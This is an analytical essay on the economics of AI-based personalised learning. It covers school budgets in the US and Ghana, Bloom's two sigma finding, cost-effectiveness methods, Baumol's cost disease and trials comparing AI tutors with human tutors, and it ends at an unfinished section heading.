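# Can AI-based personalised learning cut the cost of education, and do the savings survive scaling?

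## What it means to cut the cost of teaching

Personalised learning is teaching that adjusts the next exercise, the pace of the course and the response to a wrong answer to suit each student. Human tutors have always worked this way. Schools have used software to do this for decades, and since 2023 they have also used a newer kind of program.

The older kind is adaptive software, which chooses each student's next exercise from their past answers and gives feedback that its developers wrote in advance. An AI tutor runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text that can produce its own, and the student learns by conversing with it. Burns (2026) compares the two in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring*. Scripted software struggles when a student asks something its developers did not foresee, and building it means writing a large bank of questions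 and sorting them by difficulty. A language model can answer follow-up questions in the student's own terms and create new exercises on the spot, which removes much of that writing. It can also make mistakes, and students may come to rely on it.

Companies promote both kinds as a way to give every student something like a private tutor for a small fraction of a tutor's price. Whether the software would therefore make education cheaper depends on what schools spend their money on now.

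### Where a school's money goes

US public schools spend most of their running costs on staff. In 2023–24 those costs were $17,644 per pupil, according to the federal government's annual count, *Revenues and Expenditures for Public Elementary and Secondary Education* (Moore and Nelson, 2026). The figure excludes building work and interest on debt, and it ranges from $11,167 in Idaho to $31,887 in the District of Columbia. Salaries and benefits made up 76.8% of the national figure, or about $13,550 per pupil, which left about $4,100 for everything else, including software licences.

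Pay takes a larger share of the budget in Ghana. The Ministry of Education's *2026 Budget Estimates* (2025) allocates GHS 9.53 billion to basic education, which runs from kindergarten to junior high school, and GHS 8.62 billion of that (90%) is pay. The budget gives no per-pupil figures, and it lists another GHS 13.1 billion of school pay under a management heading without splitting it by level. Adding up every line below university and dividing by the enrolment implied by the ministry's teacher numbers and class ratios gives a rough estimate of about GHS 4,800 per pupil, a little over $400 at late-2025 exchange rates.

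After pay, the 2026 budget leaves only about GHS 200 per pupil in basic education, much of it from donors. UNICEF's *Education Budget Brief 2025* (2025) reports that GETFund, a separate state fund, set aside GHS 966 million for basic education in 2025. That is roughly as much again, so the two together provide less than $40 per pupil a year for textbooks, desks, classrooms and digital devices.

A programme that doesn't change staffing can only find savings in about a quarter of the running budget in the United States and about a tenth of the ministry's basic-education budget in Ghana, and it usually increases spending there. Large savings have to come from payroll, through fewer teachers, bigger classes or lower-paid adults in the classroom. Payroll is also the part that tends to grow, because teachers' wages have to keep up with wages in industries where productivity rises every year.

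### Bloom's two sigmas

The idea that individual teaching is worth pursuing at scale owes much to *The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984), which reported experiments by two of Bloom's doctoral students at the University of Chicago, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned children in grades four, five and eight to an ordinary class of about 30, a class of the same size that added regular tests, feedback and retests (mastery learning), or a tutor who taught one to three children at a time. All the children studied probability or cartography for 11 lessons over three weeks.

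The average tutored student finished about two standard deviations above the ordinary class's average, and mastery learning produced a gain of about one. A standard deviation (SD, or "sigma") measures how widely scores spread around their average. A gain of 0.1 SD moves a middle-ranked student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and a gain of 2 SD moves the same student to the 98th.

Bloom took this as proof that most children could learn far more than they did, but he wrote that one-to-one tutoring was "too costly for most societies to bear on a large scale." His "2 sigma problem" was to find methods that worked as well as tutoring and that an ordinary teacher could use with an ordinary class at little extra cost. His group mainly tried combining classroom methods. One combination, mastery learning plus a week of catching up on prerequisites, reached about 1.6 SD.

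Software developers later took up the problem. In May 2023, Sal Khan, the founder of the online-lesson site Khan Academy, promoted his AI tutor Khanmigo in a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution".

Two sigmas is the wrong number to plan with, though, because nobody has replicated it and tutoring was only part of the effect. In 2024 Paul von Hippel, a professor of public affairs at the University of Texas, went back to the original dissertations for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*. He found that the experiments were small but well designed, and that the effect was real. But the tutored students also took extra quizzes with corrections, got about an hour more teaching a week and had specially trained tutors. The test covered only the three weeks' material, on topics new to the children, and effects are much larger on narrow tests than on broad ones. Students who had mastery learning and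 no tutor gained about 1.1 SD, which leaves roughly 0.9 for the tutoring itself. A 1982 review by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik had already put the average effect of tutoring at 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the researchers and 0.27 SD on standardised ones.

Modern reviews find effects close to that second figure. *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) pooled 89 randomised trials of human tutoring and found an average gain of 0.288 SD, enough to move a middle-ranked student to about the 61st percentile. *Tutoring*, a handbook chapter by Loeb and Robinson, gives a range of 0.29 to 0.37 SD across several such reviews. These are large effects for education research, where most programmes achieve 0.1 SD or less, but they shrink as tutoring programmes grow. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) estimates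 an effect of 0.16 SD for programmes serving 1,000 students or more.

Saga Education, a well-studied American provider, gives high-school students a 45-minute maths session every school day, with one trained tutor for every two students. It costs $3,500 to $4,300 per student a year and raised maths scores by 0.16 to 0.37 SD, as Education Next reports. Less intensive versions cost less. *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025), which covers tutoring in eight American school systems in 2023–24, estimates about $2,000 per student for high-dosage tutoring, which means several sessions a week. Adding $2,000 to $4,300 to the $17,644 spent on each American pupil would raise running costs by 11% to 24%, for one subject. Bloom's objection to the cost therefore applies even to tutoring with about a sixth of the effect he reported.

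### Three different savings

People who say that software cuts the cost of teaching may mean any of three things.

- **Lower spending.** The school system spends less per student than it did before.
- **Better value.** Students learn more for the same money, or the extra learning costs less than it would by some other route.
- **Cheaper than a tutor.** The software costs less than a person doing the same job.

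Khanmigo sold to families for $99 a year in 2024, under 3% of the lowest price for Saga tutoring. But a school saves that difference only if it was already buying tutoring, and most are not. *What is the cost of Personalized Learning* (Bhatt, 2026) cites federal survey figures showing that about 40% of US public schools say they offer high-dosage tutoring and about 10% of students receive it.

A hypothetical school has 500 students, spends $17,000 on each, and employs no tutors. It buys an AI tutor at $30 per student ($15,000), pays a lab supervisor $45,000 to keep the machines running and the students on task, and spends $20,000 on repairs and teacher training.

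| | Per student | Whole school |
|---|---|---|
| Spending before | $17,000 | $8,500,000 |
| Human tutoring for everyone (not bought) | $2,000 | $1,000,000 |
| AI tutor, supervisor, repairs and training | $160 | $80,000 |
| Spending after | $17,160 | $8,580,000 |

The AI tutor costs 92% less than human tutoring, but it has added $80,000 to the school's budget. If the average student gains 0.04 SD, the school has bought learning more cheaply than it could have from tutors. To spend less than before, the school has to give something up. It could leave a $100,000 teaching post vacant and save a net $20,000, about $40 per student, but it would then need to know how the larger classes affected learning. Or, if it had been paying $100,000 for tutors for its 50 weakest students, it could save the same amount by taking those tutors away.

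A programme can return more to society than it costs without saving the school any money. Bhatt estimates that each dollar spent on high-dosage tutoring returns $1.54 to $2.08, depending on how one values the gain in test scores, but that return comes as higher earnings once the students are adults.

### Counting the cost

The licence fee is the easiest cost to find and often a minor one. In the invented school it is $30 of the $160. To find the rest, researchers use the ingredients method, set out by the economist Henry Levin and co-authors. Bhatt describes how the Chicago study did this. The team listed every resource the programme used, whoever paid for it, and recorded how much of each the schools used, based on interviews with school coordinators and surveys of tutors. It then priced everything at standard national rates, so that another district could tell what the same programme would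 cost there, and divided the total by the number of students. Scammacca, Swanson and colleagues (2025) used the same method to cost a reading programme in YMCA after-school clubs.

The method counts costs that don't appear on any invoice. In the Chicago study, tutors' time made up 54% of the cost, training and management outside the school 22%, school staff time about 16%, and materials and equipment 8%. The school already employed these staff and had moved them over from other work, so a district that looks only at its new bills will miss the cost of their time.

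Analysts distinguish the cost to the school from the cost to society, which includes what volunteers, donors and families contribute. In *Incorporating Tutoring Cost Analysis into Program Evaluation Research*, Storey (2025) scored an online reading-tutoring programme in a Louisiana district at 2.9 for cost-effectiveness when he counted only the school's costs and at 2.6 when he counted everyone's (higher is better). Free pilots and donated laptops can make the gap much wider, and the donor may not pay a second time.

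Whose money to count is one choice. Another is whether to report the full cost per student or only the incremental cost, meaning what the programme adds to existing spending. Value for money needs the incremental cost, set against the learning the programme added:

*dollars per 0.1 SD = incremental cost per student × 0.1 ÷ gain in SD*

A programme that costs $300 per student and raises scores by 0.15 SD therefore costs $200 per 0.1 SD. Many American analysts instead report learning per $1,000. Harvard SDP, a Harvard project that trains education analysts, does this with months of learning. Dividing $100 by the SD gained per $1,000 gives the cost per 0.1 SD. Bhatt reports 0.04 SD per $1,000 for high-dosage tutoring, or $2,500 per 0.1 SD.

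That number is less certain than it looks. It corresponds to a cost of $1,203 per student for the programmes as designed. A year earlier, Bhatt and colleagues estimated a cost of about $2,000 and a gain of 0.055 SD, or about $3,600 per 0.1 SD. Saga's range is roughly $950 to $2,700 per 0.1 SD. Costs from different years and studies are not exactly comparable, but Saga cost around twice as much per student and was at least as cost-effective, quite possibly much more so. The likely reason is that its students received more tutoring, 2,030 to 4,940 minutes in the Saga trials against 631 to 2,287 minutes over the year in the 2023–24 programmes. Cutting a programme's cost by reducing the teaching in it can leave the cost of a given learning gain unchanged, or raise it.

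The learning gains at the bottom of the fraction also need careful comparison. Across tutoring trials, Kraft and colleagues found that tests written by the researchers add about 0.22 SD to the measured effect, so a gain on one is not equivalent to the same gain on a state exam. They also point out that a trial which recruits only low scorers has a narrow spread of marks. Dividing by that spread makes the same improvement look bigger than dividing by the spread among all students.

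### Offered or used

A final mistake is to overlook whose gain was measured. When a school buys a program for 100 students, some usually don't use it. The effect of assignment is the average gain among everyone offered the program, including those who never used it, while the effect on users covers only those who took part.

Say a school pays $50 each for 100 students to use a program. Twenty use it regularly and gain 0.30 SD, and the other 80 ignore it and gain nothing. The effect of assignment, averaged over all 100 students, is 0.06 SD, so the school pays $83 per 0.1 SD. Dividing the $50 by the users' 0.30 SD gives $17 per 0.1 SD, a fifth of the true cost, because it leaves out the 80 unused licences. The effect on users is valid if the cost is also per user ($250 here), which again gives $83.

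Measuring the effect on users is also harder. Keen students who log on every day might have improved anyway, so comparing them with classmates who never log on doesn't isolate the effect of the software. In a randomised trial, researchers can divide the effect of assignment by the share of students who took part, assuming the offer itself has no effect on those who decline it. The 0.055 SD from Bhatt and colleagues is an effect on participants, so the average student offered tutoring gained less. Kraft and colleagues prefer the effect of assignment in their review, because policymakers usually want to know what a programme will do as schools actually run it.

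The choice hardly mattered in the early tutoring trials, because the programmes were small and nearly every student assigned to a tutor turned up. Loeb and Robinson warn that take-up is often substantially lower for AI tutoring, and for any tutoring that students have to opt into.

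## What economic models predict about AI and the cost of education

Baumol's cost disease is economists' standard explanation for why teaching gets more expensive even when schools waste nothing. The economist William Baumol set it out in the 1960s, first with William Bowen in a study of the performing arts. The theory predicts that a lesson will keep getting more expensive as long as it takes the same amount of a teacher's time.

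### Baumol's cost disease

The usual example is a string quartet. Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 took four musicians 40 minutes to play in both 1826 and 2010, or about 2.7 hours of labour. *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) values that labour at the average production worker's wage, which rose from $1.14 an hour in 1826 to $26.44 in 2010, after inflation. At those wages, the performance cost $3.02 in 1826 and $70.33 in 2010, 23 times as much, although the musicians were no less efficient. Wages rose because workers in other industries learned to produce far more in an hour, and orchestras had to raise pay too or lose their players.

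Suppose a teacher costs a school $100,000 a year and has 20 students, or $5,000 per student. When other employers of graduates become more productive and raise pay, the school has to follow or lose its staff. But the teacher still needs a year to teach 20 students a year of maths, so the school gets no extra teaching for the higher pay. If pay grows 2% a year faster than prices, the same teaching costs about $6,100 per student in today's money after ten years.

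American schools partly fit this pattern. Helland and Tabarrok report that spending per student rose about 5.5-fold, from $2,311 in 1950 to $12,673 in 2013, in 2015 dollars. Instructional spending per teacher, roughly 90% of which is pay and benefits, rose 2.6-fold, from $33,875 to $88,626. Most of the remaining factor of about 2.1 comes from schools employing more teachers per student. Baumol's mechanism explains why teachers became more expensive but not, by itself, why schools hired more of them. Helland and Tabarrok argue that a richer country can afford more teaching and has chosen to buy it.

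They also compared 139 American industries and found that prices rose most where productivity grew slowly and many workers were graduates. Increases in regulation and market concentration explained little of the difference between industries.

### How much of the rise it explains

Few economists reject the idea that rising productivity in manufacturing pushes up the cost of services such as education. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* reports that 59% of leading American economists on a 2017 University of Chicago panel agreed with it, or 88% after weighting the answers by confidence. In her answer, published by the Kent Clark Center, the Stanford economist Caroline Hoxby wrote that the theory follows from first principles but that economists greatly overstate its importance in education.

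Hoxby (2004), in *Productivity in Education*, divided American test scores by spending per pupil and found that schools' productivity fell by about half between 1970 and 2000, from 58 to 30 percentile points per $1,000. Scores stayed flat while real spending per pupil rose from $4,800 to $9,230. Rising pay would lower productivity measured this way even in a well-run school, so the fall is not in itself evidence against Baumol's cost disease. But Hoxby also considers schools' market power and the decline of performance pay as possible causes, and reviews evidence that schools become more productive when they have to compete for students.

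International evidence challenges Baumol's account more directly. The account requires only that school productivity stay constant, but *The decline of schooling productivity in OECD countries* reports that in most rich countries the price of schooling rose faster between 1970 and 1994 than it would have with constant productivity, while pupils' performance was constant at best. Something besides wages was raising the cost of schooling, and more teachers per student is an obvious candidate.

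Slate Star Codex's *Followup On The Baumol Effect* (2019) also objects that wages in education have not been rising. The objection is strongest for universities. Andrew Gillen, in Education Next's *Does the Baumol Effect Explain Rising College Costs?*, calculates that average faculty salaries rose by only 9% after inflation between 1970 and 2016. He attributes $568 of the $5,556 increase in colleges' spending per student between 1999 and 2015 to higher pay and slightly fewer students per professor. The estimate leaves out benefits, which have grown, but they would have to be very large to close that gap. Hoxby (1997), in *How the Changing Market Structure of U.S. Higher Education Explains College Tuition*, argues instead that colleges that once recruited locally began competing over wider areas, which can explain real tuition increases of about 50% at selective private colleges.

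Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Tabarrok's at George Mason University, accepts most of Helland and Tabarrok's facts but rejects their interpretation. Writing on the economics site Econlib, he doubts that the Baumol effect caused even half of the price rise in education and health care. Governments pay for most schooling, and he argues that prices could easily halve if customers paid for it themselves. He also argues that an unchanged rule can raise costs over time. A rent ceiling set far above market rents has no effect until rents reach it, then causes a shortage. By the same reasoning, requiring primary teachers to hold a degree adds little cost while graduates' pay is low, but a lot once other employers bid it up.

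*Disease or Utopia?* (2014), by Xin Chen and a co-author, reports a test that supports Baumol's explanation of rising school costs. It finds that manufacturing productivity growth reduced the number of teachers per pupil in American data. This is the expected result if economic growth raises school costs mainly by making teachers more expensive, because schools would then employ fewer per pupil. If growth raised costs mainly because richer societies want more teaching, it should have increased the number of teachers per pupil.

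Baumol's mechanism is therefore real and probably large for American schools over the long run, but it does not explain recent college costs well, and it leaves out decisions about how many staff to hire. AI cannot reverse increases in staffing that come from those decisions unless somebody also decides to hire fewer people.

### What AI would have to do

Helland and Tabarrok's remedy is to tie teaching to an industry where productivity is rising. If computers take over part of the teaching, that part gets cheaper as computing does, and the Baumol effect weakens to the extent that machines can replace labour.

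For this to work, each teacher has to produce more learning, either by teaching more students to the same standard or by teaching the same students more. The improvement also has to continue. If the school in the example cuts its teaching cost by a fifth once, and pay keeps rising by 2% a year, the cost returns to its original level in a little over eleven years. Students also have to accept the substitute. Car buyers don't care how many hours of labour went into the car, but someone who pays for a massage is buying another person's time. Teaching resembles both, and families who want an adult to know their child may not accept a good program as a replacement.

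Tabarrok and Caplan disagree about whether productivity gains from AI would lower the cost of education. In an exchange that Caplan published, Tabarrok says that prices will not reverse their 70-year trend until AI and robots improve productivity in services faster than in manufacturing. Caplan replies that education will barely change even then, because publicly funded schools have little reason to cut costs and long-standing regulations would stop them if they tried. A program that teaches well without reducing school budgets would therefore support Caplan's view.

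### The cost formula

A student in a class of 20 uses a twentieth of a teacher, as Hanushek and Ettema (2017), in *Defining Productivity in Education*, put it. Adding the other costs of using software gives a simple formula:

*cost per student = teacher cost ÷ class size + licence and devices + supervision + fixed costs ÷ number of students*

The figures below are invented for illustration. The teacher costs $100,000, software and devices cost $115 per student a year, and supervision and fixed costs are zero for now.

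| | Class size | Teacher, per student | Software and devices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 20 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Software, same class | 20 | $5,000 | $115 | $5,115 |
| Break-even | 20.5 | $4,878 | $115 | $4,993 |
| Saving of a fifth | 26 | $3,846 | $115 | $3,961 |
| Free software, saving of a fifth | 25 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |

The software pays for itself if the average class grows by half a student, which in a school of 500 means losing a little over half of one teaching post out of 25. Saving a fifth means losing five or six posts. Making the software free barely changes this, since the average class would still have to grow to 25 students instead of about 26. Nearly all of the saving comes from staffing, and a lower licence fee can add at most $115.

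Even the larger saving, a fifth of $5,000, is $1,000. That is under 6% of the $17,644 per pupil that American public schools spend on running costs, because much of that money goes on other staff, buildings and transport.

How much supervision changes the result depends on how many students each adult covers. One lab supervisor costing $45,000 for 500 students adds $90 per student and raises the class size needed to save a fifth only from 25.7 to 26.4. If every class has its own supervisor as well as a teacher, classes have to grow to about 30 students just to break even.

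The formula gives very different results where teachers are paid less. In a hypothetical low-income country where a teacher costs $6,000 and has 35 students, teaching costs $171 per student. Software at $115 per student would break even only if the class grew to 106 students, while software at $10 would break even at about 37. Baumol's logic implies that software is most attractive where wages are high, so in poorer countries the case for it has to rest mainly on better learning and a very low price.

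The formula leaves out learning, so a school that moves from 20 students to 26 shows a saving even if its students learn less.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two inputs substitutes when a fall in the price of one leads buyers to use less of the other, and complements when it leads them to use more. Software is a substitute for teachers if it takes over work a school would otherwise pay them to do, and a complement if it makes an hour of a teacher's time more productive and therefore more worth buying.

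If software substitutes for staff, a school can spend less, but students bear the risk that it teaches worse than the person it replaced. If it complements staff, the school spends more, and the benefit is extra learning.

The same program can be either, depending on what the school does with its staff. Suppose students in the invented school spend a fifth of the week on software, 40 to a room, with a $45,000 supervisor. Supervision costs $225 per student for that time. If the school cuts a fifth of its teaching posts, the total is $4,340 per student, a saving of $660. If it keeps all its teachers and uses their free time for planning or small groups, the total is $5,340. The $1,000 difference is the cost of the teaching posts. Similarly, software that marks homework replaces the teacher at one task, but the school saves money only if it then employs fewer teacher hours.

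Most advocates describe AI tutors as complements to teachers. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) expresses hope for AI that works alongside teachers but leaves open how well AI tutors can complement human teaching. It also warns that time with software could displace time with teachers and classmates, leaving students less practice in communicating and working together. If AI tutors are complements, schools that use them well should end up spending more.

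### Two recent models of AI in schools

Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, models a planner who divides a fixed amount of student time between two skills. Skill A is routine, such as basic coding, and skill B is something like negotiation or critical thinking. The planner chooses the split that maximises

*value of A × amount of A learned + value of B × amount of B learned*

Peterson assumes that AI helps teachers more with skill A than with skill B, and that it also lowers the wage that A earns at work. A naive planner keeps valuing both skills at today's wages and gives A more time because it has become easier to teach. An informed planner foresees the fall in A's wage and gives it less time. The gap between their choices widens as AI spreads.

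That last result also depends on assuming that the fall in wages outweighs the gain in teaching. The evidence behind the model is thin. Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would help in teaching various skills, then compared their ratings for 90 skills with an index of automation risk built with language models. The correlation was 0.377, which he treats as motivation for the model and not as a test of it.

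The baseline model has no school budget, teachers' pay or class sizes. The scarce resource is student time, and the amount of AI in schools rises automatically with the amount in the wider economy, whatever it costs, so the model does not estimate how much AI schools would buy at a lower price. An extension lets the school choose how much costly AI to adopt, and the school adopts too much because it counts test scores and ignores unmeasured skills such as persistence. This is a reason for caution with dollars per 0.1 SD, because a program that raises scores on one test by taking time from skills the test leaves out will look cheaper than it is.

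In *Course design in the age of AI*, Davies (2026) models the student's effort instead. The student can do each of a series of tasks or hand it to an AI, but only doing the task takes effort and builds skill. The student cares only about the finished work, while the teacher cares only about skill and can adjust how much each task rewards effort rather than judgement about which method to use. Output is *effort^η × skill^(1−η)*, where η is the weight on effort, and skill grows in proportion to effort.

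Without AI, the teacher sets effort-heavy tasks first and moves towards judgement as students improve. With AI, beginners would hand those early tasks to the AI, so the teacher has to make the tasks depend more on judgement, where students can still outperform it. This keeps students working, but they put in less effort and learn less than they would without AI, and the loss is greater when the AI is better.

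Effort falls more among weaker students. With the student's motivation set at 1 and the AI's output at 2, Davies's equations imply that a student with skill 5 puts about 5% less effort into the redesigned task than into the best task without AI, while a student with skill 3 puts in about a third less. If a student's skill is below the AI's output, no redesign works, and the teacher has to prevent the student from using AI. Davies also considers AI that makes effort more productive. Improving that kind of AI helps strong students learn faster but makes weak students learn more slowly, because weak students are still tempted to hand the work over to the AI.

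Davies's model also leaves out prices, wages and class sizes, and it assumes that teachers can redesign a course at no cost. In a real school, rewriting tasks takes paid hours, and keeping students off a chatbot requires adult supervision. The model therefore points to costs that a licence fee leaves out, but it doesn't estimate them. It also covers AI that will do students' work on request. A tutor built to withhold answers should tempt students less, provided they have no other chatbot open.

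### Why costs and effects change with scale

Scaling up lowers the cost of software per student but can raise the cost of people. Developers pay most of the cost of building a program once, so the last term in the formula shrinks as more students use it. Helland and Tabarrok point out that a $100,000 course costs $10 per student if 10,000 students take it, but $2,500 per student in a class of 40. Once a program has a few hundred thousand students, there is little fixed cost per student left to save, while each student still adds costs for devices, supervision and the computing that AI conversations use.

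Davis, Guryan, Hallberg and Ludwig (2017) argue in *The Economics of Scale-Up* that most social programmes are hard to expand because they depend on workers whose skill varies, and good ones are hard to find. A tutoring provider with 100 posts and 1,000 applicants can hire the best tenth. With 500 posts and the same applicants, it has to hire half of them. It can raise pay to attract better candidates, which increases the cost per student, or hold pay steady and accept worse teaching. Either way, the small trial makes the large programme look better than it will be. They propose ranking the applicants, working out whom the provider would hire at the larger size, and recruiting a random sample of those people for the small trial.

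The strongest economic argument for AI tutoring at scale is that it reduces the need for good tutors, who are hard to find. A program that lets each tutor teach twice as many students halves the number of tutors a provider has to recruit, and a program that needs no tutors removes the need to recruit them. Recruitment has already limited attempts to expand human tutoring online. The National Academies' report lists trouble hiring and keeping effective tutors among the obstacles, along with low take-up by children and parents. Software addresses only the shortage of tutors, and it may need scarce workers of its own to get students to log on.

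In *The Voltage Effect* (2022), the economist John List uses the term "voltage drop" for a programme's loss of effect as it grows, and he gives several causes. The first result may have been a fluke. The trial may have recruited unusually keen students, or depended on unusually good staff or conditions that ordinary schools lack. The programme may have side effects that appear only when many people take part, and its cost per student may rise with size. Kraft and colleagues' estimates for human tutoring fit this pattern, with smaller effects in programmes of 1,000 students or more. If the learning gain halves, the cost per student must also halve for the school to get the same learning for its money.

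Software avoids one of these causes because every school gets the same code. The others can still affect it, especially where students' time on the program depends on a keen teacher or a trial-funded supervisor. This suggests checking for voltage loss in minutes of use before checking the quality of the program.

### Predictions the cases can test

- Spending per student should fall only where schools employ fewer or cheaper adults per student. Elsewhere, software should add to the budget, however low its price.
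- If Caplan is right, publicly funded schools will seldom cut staff even when the software works, and savings will appear mainly where institutions compete on price or run short of money. If Helland and Tabarrok are right, savings should follow once the software is good enough.
- In low-income countries software should rarely pay for itself through staffing. It should be worth buying only if it costs a few dollars per student or produces large gains.
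- Effects should shrink as programmes grow, and most of the loss should come with a fall in the time students spend on the program.
- Removing supervisors should often be a false economy. With software at $115 and supervision at $90, cutting the supervisor reduces the cost by 44%, so it improves value only if students keep more than 56% of their learning gain.
- Where students can get an AI to do the work for them, weaker students should gain least, and an average gain may hide losses among them.

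## AI tutors priced against human tutors in single sessions

The strongest evidence that an AI tutor can match a human one for a tiny fraction of the price comes from adults preparing for an exam in one-hour sessions. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people working on GRE-style questions. The GRE is an exam many American graduate schools use for admissions.

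### An hour of GRE tutoring

Each participant took a 27-question test in either the Quantitative (maths) or the Verbal section. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an hour of typed chat with one of 13 AI tutors, an hour's video call with an experienced GRE tutor, or an hour of videos unrelated to the exam. Afterwards everyone took a second test without help, with questions matched to the first test by topic and difficulty. Testing without help matters because gains from AI tools can weaken or disappear when students have to work without them, according to Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review of research on AI in schools.

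The AI tutors were general-purpose language models with two short prompts, one for planning the lesson and one for the conversation. Both the AI and human tutors had access to the student's mistakes on the first test but not to the questions on the second.

The untutored group improved by about 8 percentage points just from reviewing their mistakes and sitting a second test. Compared with that group, AI tutoring added 6.15 points (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21), or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27, and human tutoring added 7.04 points.

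The researchers ran an equivalence test to check whether those two gains were effectively the same. An ordinary significance test may find no difference only because the study was too small. An equivalence test sets a margin that counts as "close enough" and succeeds only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. Here the margin was 4.09 points either way, and AI tutoring came out 0.58 points behind, with an interval from 2.18 points behind to 1.03 ahead, so the test succeeded.

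The equivalence margin is generous. An AI tutor that fell 4 points short of human tutors would still have counted as equivalent, despite losing more than half of their 7-point advantage over no tutoring. The interval is more informative, and at its lower end the AI tutor loses about 30% of that advantage.

The AI tutors did not establish equivalence with human tutors in Verbal. They were 2.19 points behind, with an interval from 4.31 to 0.07 points behind, which extends past the section's 3.89-point margin. In Quantitative they were slightly ahead. The human sample was also small, at 140 sessions with nine tutors per section, and a simpler analysis that ignored starting scores did not establish equivalence in either section. The data support near-parity in maths and a small human lead in verbal reasoning.

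### Where "918 times cheaper" comes from

Computing costs ranged from $0.067 a session for Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model from Google, to $21.24 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The researchers assumed that a human tutor costs $75 an hour. Paying more for a model bought no detectable extra learning, as a test across 12 of the AI tutors detected no differences (p = 0.755).

The headline ratio uses the cheapest model and divides each session's cost by the average rise in score:

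| | Gemma 4 31B | Human tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one session | $0.0667 | $75 |
| Average rise in score, in points | 12.74 | 15.61 |
| Cost per point | $0.0052 | $4.81 |

The human tutor cost $4.81 per point gained and Gemma cost $0.0052, a ratio of 918 before rounding. Both gains include the roughly 8 points that people gained without any tutor. The gain over the untutored group alone, adjusted for starting scores, cost about $0.013 per point with Gemma and $10.56 with the human, which lowers the ratio to about 840.

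Two choices matter more than that correction. Gemma narrowly passed its equivalence test (p = 0.044), one of twelve that were not adjusted for multiple testing. The headline would also have been much less striking with the most expensive model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which costs only about three and a half times less per session than the tutor.

### What the ratio leaves out

The $75 is an advertised rate from a test-preparation company's website, dated 2018. That price has to cover the company's overheads as well as the tutor. The AI figure covers only computing and excludes the chat software, the practice panel, the staff who ran the sessions, and the exam writers whose first test determined what the AI taught.

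The comparison also excludes the cost of getting people to take part. Northcutt and colleagues invited about 70,000 people and paid each participant $50 for completing a session, about 750 times what Gemma's computing cost. Adding $50 to both sides makes the human session two and a half times as expensive as the AI session, rather than 918 times. This adjustment overstates the cost of getting people to take part, because the $50 also paid for up to an hour and a half of testing. But schools also have to get students to sit down and work, usually by employing adults.

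The researchers also excluded 267 sessions for too little effort on the tests, 173 because the person didn't finish, and 186 because the person barely used the AI tutor. The last exclusion did not favour the AI, since restoring 184 of those sessions narrowed the gap with human tutors from 0.58 points to 0.43. But schools also pay for tutoring students who make no effort, and the study left such sessions out.

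All six authors work for Handshake AI, which funded the study, and the participants came from Handshake's platform. The data and code are public, so outsiders can check the calculations.

The study's most important design gap is that nobody spent the hour working through GRE problems alone, so the 6-point gain combines the effect of a tutor with the effect of practice. Practice may account for much of the gain. Among people who used AI tutors for the Quantitative section, every ten extra practice problems answered correctly was associated with a further 5.6 points of improvement, although more motivated or more able students may have done more problems.

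### A human checking every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, describes a seven-week trial that did include a cheap alternative to tutoring. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either the cheap alternative, a hint written in advance, or a live chat. A randomly chosen half of the chats were with a human tutor working alone. In the rest, LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted each message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it.

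Tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, and a later check found five factual errors. Their most common reason for rewriting a draft was to move the conversation along, because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience.

When pupils moved on to a new topic, those who had chatted with the supervised AI got the first question right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those helped by a human tutor alone and 56.2% for those given a hint. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 ahead. Eedi called these findings "signposts, not conclusions" in *Launched*, its announcement of the next trial.

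According to an appendix, the computing for one chat costs about half a US cent (£0.0037) at commercial prices. The average online tutor in Britain charges £35.29 an hour. To find out how many chats one tutor could handle, Eedi ran a simulation in which six tutors played pupils and six others tutored them until they could not keep up.

| | Tutor alone | Tutor checking the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per chat | 3.9 | 5.1 |
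| Chats at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Chats per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Tutor's pay per chat | £0.997 | £0.857 |
| Computing per chat | none | £0.0037 |
| Total per chat | £0.997 | £0.861 |

The AI cut the cost of a chat by 13.6%. More than 99% of what remains is the tutor's pay, so free computing would save less than half a penny. Taking the tutor away would cut the cost by a factor of more than 230. The arithmetic is

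*cost per chat = tutor's hourly pay ÷ chats per hour + computing*

and for a chat to cost a tenth of what a tutor alone costs, one person would have to cover about 370 chats an hour, or one every ten seconds. Nobody can read every message at that pace. The simulation also assumes that pupils keep arriving. In the real trial tutors stayed on call during lessons, and the estimate doesn't price their waiting time.

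The human tutor in this trial cost about £1 a chat, because each pupil needed only a few minutes and the tutor could handle two or three at once. StudentBench's $75 is the price of an hour of a tutor's undivided attention. Typed chat makes human tutoring much cheaper even without AI, so part of the gap between $0.067 and $75 comes from the format.

Eedi accepts that having a person check every message is too expensive. Its chief impact officer, Bibi Groot, called this "not a scalable solution" in The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026). In September 2026 the company began a trial with more than 15,000 students in which the AI talks to them directly and a person steps in only when a conversation goes wrong.

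### Compared with a class, or with revising alone

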